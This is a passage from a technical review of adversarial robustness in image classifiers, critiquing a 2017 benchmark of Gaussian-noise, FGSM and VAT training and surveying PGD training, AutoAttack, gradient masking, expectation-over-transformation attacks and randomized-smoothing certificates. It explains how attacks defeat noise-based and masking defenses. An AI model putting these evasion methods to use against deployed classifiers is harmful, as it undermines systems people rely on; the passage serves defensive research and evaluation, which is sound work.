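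Developers normally generate new FGSM examples at every training update. Examples made in advance cover only the first network's weak directions. As the second network learns to handle them, its gradients change, and it becomes weak in new directions that the training set doesn't cover. An attacker who runs FGSM on the finished network finds these directions immediately.

If this reading is right, the benchmark provides little evidence about FGSM adversarial training in its usual form, because it compares ten random copies per image with one adversarial copy that is out of date by the time the network trains on it.

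The same doubt applies to VAT. The slides class it as data augmentation and describe it as also training with virtual adversarial examples, so it is unclear whether the benchmark used the VAT penalty or only added labelled examples to the training set. The penalty uses the model's current prediction at every update, so training on a fixed set of examples would be a different method.

### The re-test by Carlini and Wagner

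Within months of the paper's first appearance, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the noise defense and ran their own L2 attack against it. They could not obtain the source code, so they worked from the description in the paper. For each of the first 1,000 test images they picked a wrong class at random and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. The attack succeeded every time, on every network. The average L2 lengths of the changes were:

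| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU only | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Both | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Noise training alone lengthened the necessary change by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, compared with 118% in the original test with FGSM. The results are not strictly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner measured absolute lengths and chose a target class for each image. Still, most of the original advantage seems to have come from FGSM failing to find short changes that would have fooled the noise-trained network.

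The bounded ReLU adds 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10 when used alone, and almost nothing once the network trains on noise. (Carlini and Wagner give 30% as the increase for the full defense on MNIST. Their own figures put it at 26%, and the 30% belongs to noise alone.)

These lengths are small compared with the training noise. A network trained on MNIST images with noise of length 8.4 can be fooled by a change of length 2.66. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.66 spread evenly over the image would move each value by about 3 of the 255 steps, compared with about 2.6 for the change that fools the undefended network. Zantedeschi and colleagues had claimed only that attacks on their defended network would become visible, not that it was completely secure. Carlini and Wagner found the adversarial examples no easier to see than those for an undefended network.

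Carlini and Wagner describe training the network only on noisy images, with fresh noise for each, whereas Zantedeschi and colleagues trained on the clean images plus ten noisy copies. Fresh noise should if anything help, so this difference is unlikely to explain the poor result. Carlini and Wagner add that adversarial training increases the change needed to fool the network by much more than noise does, but they cite Mądry and colleagues for this and did not test it alongside noise.

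### Black-box results

These are the plain network's MNIST accuracies on adversarial examples made on the undefended ResNet, with one column for each kind of training:

| Attack | Undefended | FGSM training | VAT | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.46% | 91.86% | 97.53% | 98.47% |
| Random step, then FGSM | 40.70% | 49.77% | 74.35% | 80.25% |
| DeepFool | 92.95% | 85.91% | 96.03% | 97.84% |
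| Saliency map | 97.95% | 98.62% | 98.26% | 98.96% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.10% | 97.71% | 96.11% | 97.87% |

Gaussian noise gives the highest accuracy under every attack. Its margin over VAT is between 0.7 and 1.8 points, except under the random-step attack, where it is almost 6 points. An early draft of the paper also reports accuracy on virtual adversarial examples made on the ResNet, which was 96.78% with Gaussian noise, 96.21% with VAT and 91.99% for the undefended network.

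Four of the five attacks were too weak to test a defense properly, since the undefended network classified at least 92% of their images correctly. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that fools the ResNet, so their images usually end up just past the ResNet's decision boundary. Another network's boundary often lies a little further away, so that network still classifies the image correctly. An attacker who wanted the examples to transfer would move them further past the ResNet's boundary.

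Only the random-step attack did serious damage, but its strength is unclear because Zantedeschi and colleagues do not state its ε. They used ε = 0.1 for plain FGSM. With the same ε, a random step of σ = 0.05 would use about half the allowed perturbation and should make the transferred attack weaker. But the undefended network's accuracy fell to 40.70%, compared with 73.88% under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.1. The random-step attack therefore probably used a larger ε, so the difference between the two results is not evidence about the value of a random start. Feature squeezing had the highest accuracy under this attack, at 91.09%.

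On CIFAR-10, however, the undefended network had the highest accuracy under DeepFool, the saliency-map attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under DeepFool it scored 77.76%, compared with 76.80% for Gaussian noise. This difference is small enough to be chance, at about 1.6 standard errors if all 10,000 test images were used and the two networks' errors were independent. But the result does not support the paper's conclusion that the defense produces a model that can withstand a wide range of attacks.

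The most likely explanation is that these transferred attacks barely affected any of the networks. Accuracy under an ineffective attack is close to accuracy on clean images, and the undefended network may have been slightly better on those.

That would conflict with Zantedeschi and colleagues' claim that their defense does not compromise performance on clean inputs. They give no table of clean accuracies to support this claim. It is plausible on MNIST, because a noise-trained network that classifies 98.96% of the saliency-map images correctly can hardly do much worse on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10, indirect evidence points to a small loss of clean accuracy.

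### One direction or many?

Zantedeschi and colleagues attribute their results to the number of directions that training covers. In their view, training with noise covers many directions at once, while FGSM training protects the model in one direction per image and leaves the loss sharper in the others, which black-box attacks and attacks with a random start can exploit.

Some of the black-box results fit the argument that hardening a network in one direction weakens it in others. The FGSM-trained network did 2.6 points worse than the undefended one on transferred FGSM examples and 7 points worse on transferred DeepFool examples. But it did better than the undefended network under the other three attacks, including by 9 points under the random-step attack, which should have exposed the weakness most clearly.

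VAT is harder for them to explain. It too trains on one direction at a time, and its changes on MNIST were only a quarter as long, yet it matched the white-box accuracy of ten noisy copies. Either the choice of direction matters more than the number of directions, or VAT covers several directions during training because it starts each search from a new random draw. Noise does better than VAT on relative perturbation, but its longer training changes could account for that.

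The argument also has a geometric weakness. Near an image, a ten-class network's prediction changes appreciably in at most nine directions, so covering more random directions mostly adds ones in which the prediction would hardly change.

The benchmark cannot show whether the number of directions matters, because it never varies that number on its own. A direct test would compare one noisy copy per image with ten, or give FGSM training ten different starting points around each image. The benchmark also lacks a row for uniform noise. If uniform noise of the same standard deviation had matched Gaussian noise, that would have cast doubt on the special role the paper gives the normal distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that neither of their two kinds of random noise gave useful protection against FGSM on MNIST.

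### Later side-by-side tests

No later study appears to have repeated the comparison with all four methods, but two cover parts of it. Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, used uniform noise as a baseline for their own defense, so their results include the kind of score missing from the 2017 benchmark. They tested a small convolutional network on MNIST and a large residual network on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The last two columns give accuracy under white-box FGSM.

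| Data set | Attack ε | Clean: ordinary | Clean: uniform noise | FGSM: ordinary | FGSM: uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 94.7% | 95.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 13.4% | 67.4% |

Under FGSM, uniform noise made almost no difference to accuracy on MNIST and SVHN but raised it by 54 points on CIFAR-10. A ranking from one network on one data set, such as the white-box table of 2017, may therefore not hold for other networks or data sets. Clean accuracy changed little on any data set, falling by one point on CIFAR-10 and rising slightly on SVHN.

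Chan and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Its accuracy under FGSM was 94.5%, well above that of the network trained on uniform noise, which reverses the order in the 2017 table. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 91.7%, which is the pattern that label leaking produces. Against a 20-step PGD attack it had no robustness left, while the noise-trained network kept a little (7.48%), so choosing between the two by FGSM accuracy alone would have favored the less robust one.

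Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a procedure closer to "train + attack + retrain" in *Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation*. The competition they entered allowed changes to the training images but not to the training method, so they trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, used it to generate FGSM examples, and trained a new network on those examples alone. For comparison, they trained another network on images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.07. Each training set had 50,000 images.

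The competition's test set contained clean images, images with 18 kinds of corruption, and adversarial examples made on other networks. The results for PreActResNet-18 were:

| Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 63.5% | 37.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.9% | 69.7% | 64.3% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 38.9% | 23.5% | 27.6% |

A wide residual network gave similar results. The 99.2% accuracy on clean images is unusually high for this kind of network on CIFAR-10, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the absolute figures.

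Here Gaussian noise did much better than FGSM examples with the same number of training images. Even under attack, the FGSM-trained network did worse than the one trained on clean images, and larger values of ε made it worse. Liu and colleagues think that a single large step removes too much of the original image while adding too little adversarial strength. Label leaking may also contribute. A network that learns to infer the label from the FGSM pattern can classify images without using the object in them, which would explain why accuracy was only 38.9% on clean images, which lack the pattern. Examples made in advance with PGD did not fail in this way. They protected better than Gaussian noise against the adversarial images but reduced clean accuracy more.

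The 2017 benchmark kept the clean images in the training set, which would have limited this kind of damage. Even so, both experiments indicate that Gaussian noise is the better choice when a developer has to prepare all the training images in advance. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* includes Gaussian noise augmentation as a step that adds noisy copies to a data set before training, and describes its independence from any particular attack as an important advantage.

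## Accuracy under stronger attacks and accuracy that can be guaranteed

Zantedeschi and colleagues used only FGSM for their white-box scores, and most of the advantage they found for Gaussian noise disappeared under a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. Researchers now usually test a defense with PGD or with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Even these attacks give only an upper bound on robustness. Randomized smoothing adds noise during both training and prediction. For some kinds of change to the input, it gives a radius within which no attack can change the prediction.

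### PGD training as the yardstick

PGD training, like FGSM training, is meant to train the network on the worst point near each image, but it uses several gradient steps to look for that point instead of one. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for seven steps of 2/255 on each training image.

They justify this with Danskin's theorem. If the loss has a single worst point near an image, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the gradient of the loss at that point. An update computed at that point therefore reduces the worst-case loss. PGD does not always find the worst point, so the argument holds only approximately.

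Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide residual network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network shows label leaking and has no robustness to PGD. PGD training lowers clean accuracy by eight points, and the resulting network classifies fewer than half the test images correctly under attack. But its robustness has held up under later attacks, so other defenses are usually compared with PGD training.

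### What AutoAttack adds

PGD has settings such as the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defense look strong. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the number of iterations as its only remaining free parameter. The set contains four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

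- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on ratios of logit differences, aimed at particular wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

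The second loss guards against a simple form of gradient masking. If a developer multiplies all the weights and the bias of the two-class model by 7, the boundary stays where it was, but the logit rises from 3 to 21. The probability p of the correct class is then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is p − 1 times the weights, so it is computed as zero and FGSM does not move the image. The second loss is a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when all the logits grow by the same factor, so it still gives the attacker a direction.

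PGD training keeps much of its robustness under AutoAttack. For PreActResNet-18 trained with ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports 46.95% accuracy at ε = 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. N-FGSM, which uses a single noisy gradient step, comes within about three points of these figures with the same architecture, although the results come from different papers with different training schedules.

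Noise without a gradient step does far worse at 8/255, leaving little accuracy under PGD in tests by Chan and colleagues and almost none in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

### Errors in noise predict adversarial examples

Noise training might still protect against smaller changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images come from the same weakness, so reducing one should reduce the other.

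For a linear classifier the link is exact. Let μ be the share of noisy copies of an image that the classifier gets wrong under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Then the L2 distance d from the image to the nearest error is

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10 the noisy copies themselves lie about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far. An error rate that looks small therefore implies an adversarial example that is very close.

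Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the line the formula predicts. Gaussian noise training and PGD training each increased both σ and the distance to the nearest error. Noise training had more effect on σ, and PGD training had more effect on the distance.

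Errors can be closer than the formula predicts. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 toward the class "miniature poodle", but PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024.

If a classifier's error rate on noisy copies of an image is at least μ and below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). Any classifier that makes mistakes in noise must therefore have adversarial examples near its noisy inputs. The theorem does not cover the original clean image, for which the link between errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples remains an empirical finding.

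### Why the size and norm matter

The formula also explains why noise training can work against a small L2 attack and fail against a typical L∞ attack. The table gives the error rate that a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 would need in noise with σ = 0.1 for its nearest error to be a given distance away. The last row assumes weights of equal size, so the attacker can use the full change at every pixel value.

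| Attack | L2 length | Length in units of σ | Error rate needed in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, ε = 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| L2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| L∞, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 17.4 | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁷ |

Training on sampled noise cannot teach a network to avoid errors as rare as those in the last row, because the training set will never contain one. PGD training searches for such errors instead of relying on random sampling to find them.

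Real networks make far more mistakes in noise than this. Ford and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.15 and got 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate under noise of at least one in a thousand. By the linear formula, each of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 0.31. Spread evenly over the image, that distance changes each pixel value by about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale.

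They also attacked their noise-trained networks with 100 steps of PGD. Noise training gave a moderate improvement, and PGD training did better.

### Corrupted images

On images with the kinds of damage a camera or file format might cause, noise training compares much better with PGD training. Ford and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images corrupted at five levels of severity. They drew a new σ between 0 and 0.1 for each noisy training image. The figures are accuracies averaged over the five levels.

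| Corruption | Ordinary training | PGD training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

The overall scores are almost equal, but the results vary widely by type of corruption. Noise training is best against several kinds of noise, including kinds the network did not train on, and worst on low-contrast images. At the most severe contrast reduction, accuracy was 85.7% after ordinary training, 55.3% after PGD training and 19.4% after noise training. Raising the upper limit on σ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the overall score for noise training to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

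On ImageNet, noise training with σ up to 0.4 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 45.0% to 52.6% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 75.9% to 74.2%. But the gain was fragile, even to JPEG compression that people can hardly see. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when the researchers added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the benchmark's published, JPEG-compressed images.

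Ford and colleagues suggest using accuracy in noise to check other defenses. They tested several that were already known to mask gradients, including JPEG compression, random resizing and reduced colour depth (which the 2017 comparison calls feature squeezing). None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this check would have given researchers an early reason to suspect them.

The check can also raise a false alarm. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples resists small L∞ changes but does worse in noise than an ordinary network. Its accuracy is 98.4% on clean images and 78.2% in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 99.2% and 96.9% for the ordinary network. When 20% of the pixels are turned black, its accuracy is 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. This is probably because the network learned to threshold each pixel value. Thresholding cancels any L∞ change too small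 to cross the threshold but doesn't help with larger changes to a few pixels. It also makes the network highly nonlinear.

### A task on which noise works

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a setting in which Gaussian noise removed most adversarial examples. They were testing the idea that these examples work because they leave the data manifold, the set of images the data source can produce. A network has never had to classify anything outside that set, so its answers there may be arbitrary. Nobody can say exactly which photographs belong to such a set, so they generated drawings of a single curve and had a network classify whether the curve crosses itself. A program supplied the correct labels.

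They trained ResNet-34 on 66 million such images of 60 × 60 pixels, without repeating any. The network reached 98.75% accuracy on clean images. PGD with an L2 limit of 0.15 reduced this to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats then restricted the attacker to changing the numbers that generate the curve, so that every attacked image was still a valid drawing. The most effective of these attacks reduced accuracy to 94.8%.

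Training with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.08) had a similar effect to restricting the attacker. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, so it covers a wide region around each drawing, and an attack of length 0.15 falls well inside that region. Accuracy under the unrestricted attack was 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were on drawings that are close to the true boundary between the classes and that people also find hard to judge.

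Three conditions made this result possible, and natural images meet each of them less well. The training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet, and it had no wrong or ambiguous labels. The attack was also very small, because a change of length 0.15 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel by less than one of the 255 steps in its value, although PGD can concentrate the change on a few pixels that matter. At 120 × 120 pixels, noise training still gave 96.50% accuracy at a length of 0.15, but 88.52% at 0.30, which is the same change per pixel as before. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the defense to scale indefinitely, because the region the noisy images must cover grows rapidly with the number of pixels.

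### Direct comparisons with adversarial training

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) tested Gaussian noise and adversarial training on the same small network, EfficientNet-B0, with CIFAR-10 images. They added the Gaussian noise, with a variance of 0.032 (σ ≈ 0.18), during both training and prediction. For adversarial training, they used the random-start FGSM method of Wong and colleagues.

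| Test | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Random-start FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| L∞, ε = 0.03, 10 steps | 0.2% | 25.5% | 48.1% |
| L∞, ε = 0.03, 50 steps, averaged gradients | 0.2% | 12.0% | 40.3% |
| L2, ε = 0.51 | 1.3% | 49.6% | 58.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 43.0% | 20.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.17 | 31.9% | 61.3% | 57.5% |

The gap between the two defenses is 9 points for the L2 attack and 28 points for the stronger L∞ attack. This fits the linear account, because an L2 change of 0.51 is less than three times σ, while an L∞ change of 0.03 can have an L2 length of 1.66, more than nine times σ. Noise also reduces clean accuracy slightly more than the other defense does here.

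Adding fresh noise at prediction time makes the network's gradient random, which can hinder an attacker without making the network more robust. An attacker can counter this by averaging the gradient over several draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT). This attack cut the noisy network's accuracy from 25.5% to 12.0%. Some of the drop must come from the attack's 50 steps, since accuracy also fell for the adversarially trained network, which has no noise to average. But the attack used only two draws per step, so averaging over more draws might lower the noisy network's accuracy further.

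The Carlini-Wagner result needs similar caution. The attack tends to stop just past the decision boundary, so new noise can easily push the image back across it. It also has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, which puts a network trained only for L∞ changes up to 8/255 at a disadvantage.

Noise did better on ImageNet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. Stronger noise (σ about 0.32) raised accuracy under the averaged L∞ attack at ε = 0.015, about 4/255, from 11.5% to 36.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 87.4%. Noise can therefore help against some L∞ attacks, but Stalder and colleagues did not run adversarial training on this data set, so it is unclear how much more that would have achieved.

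A second comparison used Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey images of clothing. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added noise to the outputs of the network's second convolutional layer. They shaped some of this noise to vary most along the directions in which attacks had moved those outputs. Without noise, accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.16 was zero. The shaped noise raised it to 35%, while noise of the same total variance spread evenly over all directions raised it to only 9%, so direction matters for random changes too.

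PGD training was still better, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for the shaped noise. Plain Gaussian noise on the input generally did better than the shaped noise against weak and moderate attacks, and worse against strong ones. Preble and colleagues show clean accuracy only in graphs, where it falls as the noise inside the network grows.

*Parametric Noise Injection* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019) added Gaussian noise to the weights of ResNet-20 and let training choose its strength in each layer. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reduced the noise to almost nothing, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. The resulting network had 92.11% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When training included PGD examples as well as clean images, several layers near the input kept substantial noise, and the network had 84.89% clean accuracy and 45.94% under PGD.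 He and colleagues reported gains over PGD training alone of 1.1 points on clean images and 6.8 under attack. Noise helped here as an addition to adversarial training, much as it does in N-FGSM.

### The best results on RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its main CIFAR-10 list allows L∞ changes of up to 8/255. Stalder and colleagues competed on this leaderboard by placing a preprocessor in front of large adversarially trained networks. The preprocessor adds Gaussian noise and then repeatedly applies a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour to smooth the noise without blurring edges.

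| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 90.12% | 64.40% | Not reported |
| WRN-28-10 with noise and filter | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 with noise and filter | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WRN-94-16, the best earlier network without post-processing | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not reported |

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues ranked their 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack second on the leaderboard. The top result appears to be the 75.28% that Amini and colleagues reported in 2024 for MeanSparse, with 93.6% on clean images. MeanSparse is applied to a network after adversarial training and suppresses small variations in its internal signals.

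The new network loses its 0.6-point lead over WRN-94-16 under the version of AutoAttack that averages gradients, which is the version a network with random noise calls for. There it scores 73.00%, below the 73.71% of WRN-94-16, whose predictions involve no randomness. Stalder and colleagues also suspect that the filter masks some gradients. They built a separate attack to get around this, and the preprocessor still helped, so masking probably does not explain all of the gain.

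All these networks rely on adversarial training with a multi-step search and a lot of extra data. WRN-94-16 was trained on 500 million artificial images. Stalder and colleagues used 50 million for their largest network, which took about 20 days to train on eight graphics processors.

### Randomized smoothing

A model's measured accuracy can fall if someone finds a better attack than AutoAttack. Randomized smoothing guarantees accuracy with a proof instead of testing it with attacks. To make a prediction, it has the network classify many noisy copies of the image and picks the most common class.

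Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version now in general use. They first train a network with Gaussian noise augmentation. To classify an image and compute its guaranteed radius, they do the following:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies, using the same σ as in training, and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
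3. From this count, compute p, a lower bound on the share of votes that the class would get over all possible noise. The bound is valid with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is greater than ½, return the class with the radius below. Otherwise, give no answer.

The guaranteed L2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the formula of Ford and colleagues with μ = 1 − p. It gives the exact distance to an error for a single prediction only if the network is linear, but the distance it gives for the majority vote is guaranteed for any network.

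The proof asks how quickly the vote could change as the image moves. Among all classifiers that give the winning class a share p at the original image, a linear one with its boundary at right angles to the movement loses votes fastest. After the image has moved a distance r, even that classifier still gives the class a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and this stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

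With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. If an attacker moves the image by 0.2 in the worst direction, the class keeps at least 68% of the votes. The guarantee ends at 0.32, although the actual prediction may stay the same under much larger changes.

For the two-class model, the guarantee is exact. Noise with σ = 0.25 shifts the logit by a standard deviation of 0.7, so a logit of 3 is 4.29 standard deviations from the boundary. Class A's true share of the votes is 0.99999, and the formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 4.29 = 1.07, the real distance to the boundary. A developer working from a sample could prove only a slightly smaller radius, because even if all 100,000 votes agree, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 0.95.

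Noise training matters here for a different reason than in the 2017 comparison. An ordinary network misclassifies many noisy images, so the correct class often lacks a clear majority and the guarantee has no useful radius. Noise training teaches the network to classify noisy copies correctly. The network does not have to resist attacks on individual copies, because the guarantee applies to the vote.

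### Gaussian and uniform noise give different guarantees

With uniform noise on (−λ, λ) the vote gives a guarantee in the L1 norm instead. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, give the radius as

R₁ = 2λ · (p − ½)

The noisy copies of an image fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. If an attacker changes one pixel by t, the cube shifts by t, and a fraction t/(2λ) of its volume no longer overlaps the original cube. If the attacker changes several pixels, this fraction is at most the sum of the fractions for each pixel, which is the L1 norm of the change divided by 2λ. The votes can change only where the cubes don't overlap, so the winning class keeps its majority as long as this fraction is less than p − ½.

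An L2 attacker can spread a change over all the pixels. The change in each pixel removes only a small fraction of the cubes' overlap, but the fractions that remain multiply, so the overlap soon becomes small. The table compares the guarantees on CIFAR-10 for Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 and uniform noise with λ = 0.433, which have equal variance. The Gaussian L2 radius also holds for L1, because the L2 norm of a change is never larger than its L1 norm.

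| p | Gaussian: L2 and L1 | Uniform: L1 | Uniform: L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.011 |

At p = 0.9, uniform noise guarantees a slightly larger L1 radius than Gaussian noise but an L2 radius only a fortieth as large. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the L2 radius for uniform noise would be about 0.001. For the same variance and the same p, uniform noise has the larger L1 radius only when p is below about 0.93. The uniform radius cannot exceed λ, whereas the Gaussian radius keeps growing as p approaches 1.

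In practice, the two kinds of noise can differ in variance and in the p they produce. Yang and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of trained networks, with the amount of noise chosen separately for each distribution. Of the distributions they tried, uniform noise was the best for L1. Gaussian noise remains the usual choice for L2.

Uniform noise has a smaller L2 guarantee than Gaussian noise, even though the shape of the noise hardly affects training when there are many pixels, because a guarantee has to cover every possible classifier. One such classifier could change its answer whenever a pixel lies outside the original cube. It could detect a small shift under uniform noise because that noise has sharp edges, which Gaussian noise lacks. An ordinary network instead adds up many small contributions. In the two-class model, the vote under uniform noise is nearly the same as under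 Gaussian noise and the boundary is still about 1.07 away, but the proof for uniform noise guarantees only about 0.02 in L2.

### How much accuracy can be guaranteed

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and is guaranteed to keep labeling correctly under any perturbation within that radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25 and 67% accuracy on clean images. At a radius of 1 they reached 37%, with σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy. For a radius of 3 they needed σ = 1, and certified accuracy fell to 12% and clean accuracy to 44%. More noise allows a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also hides more of the image.

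Adversarial training improves these results considerably. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use PGD to attack the smoothed classifier during training. They average the network's output over several draws of noise, find a change that lowers the average probability of the correct class, and then train on noisy copies of the changed image. The prediction step and the proof stay the same. Certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with the best σ for each radius, were:

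| L2 radius | Noise training | Noise and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.75 | 10% | 24% |

The gain is between 12 and 16 points throughout. Part of it comes from giving up clean accuracy, especially with larger σ. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues used noise training alone and got a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of about 77% with σ = 0.25 and 47% with σ = 1.

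The last row of the table can be roughly compared with PGD training. Every L∞ change of up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so a radius of 1.75 covers all of them. Smoothing with adversarial training therefore guarantees 24% accuracy against the standard L∞ attack, while PGD-trained networks of that period scored about 45% in tests, but with no guarantee. The smoothed classifier's guarantee also covers many L2 changes that exceed the L∞ limit, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

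An L∞ guarantee is even harder to get for larger images, because the σ required grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, covering 8/255 with p = 0.9 would already require a σ of 1.36, more than the whole range from black to white. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that the required noise grows at essentially the same rate for other distributions, so choosing a different one would not solve the problem.

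The largest later advance in L2 came from removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures, and gave the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with about 83% accuracy on clean images. Because the diffusion model removed the noise, the classifier didn't need the noise augmentation that Cohen and colleagues had used in training.

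In 2026, researchers were still adding noise at prediction time, but often without the vote over noisy copies that makes a guarantee possible. Stalder and colleagues consider that voting requires too much computation for real-time use, so they classify a single noisy copy. Their figures, like those of Preble and colleagues, are therefore measured accuracies that a stronger attack could lower.

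## How smoothly confidence changes around the data

Besides defending Gaussian noise on accuracy, Zantedeschi and colleagues argue that only Gaussian noise teaches the model to lower its confidence gradually as an input moves away from a training point.

Smoothness can mean several things. One is that confidence changes gradually between points, which appears as widely spaced confidence contours, the lines joining points where the model is equally confident. Another is that the loss has a small gradient at the data points, which loss sensitivity measures. Researchers also link smoothness to calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

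### Circles and half-moons in two dimensions

The claim about Gaussian noise rests on two toy data sets of two-dimensional points. In the first, one class forms a circle inside a larger circle formed by the other class. In the second, each class forms a half-moon. Zantedeschi and colleagues trained a small ReLU network with two hidden layers on each set, adding one artificial point for every original and clipping it to the input range.

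| Artificial point | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| FGSM, L2 version | ε = 0.3 |
| VAT | ε = 0.3 |
| Saliency map | Steps of 0.1 in a single input |
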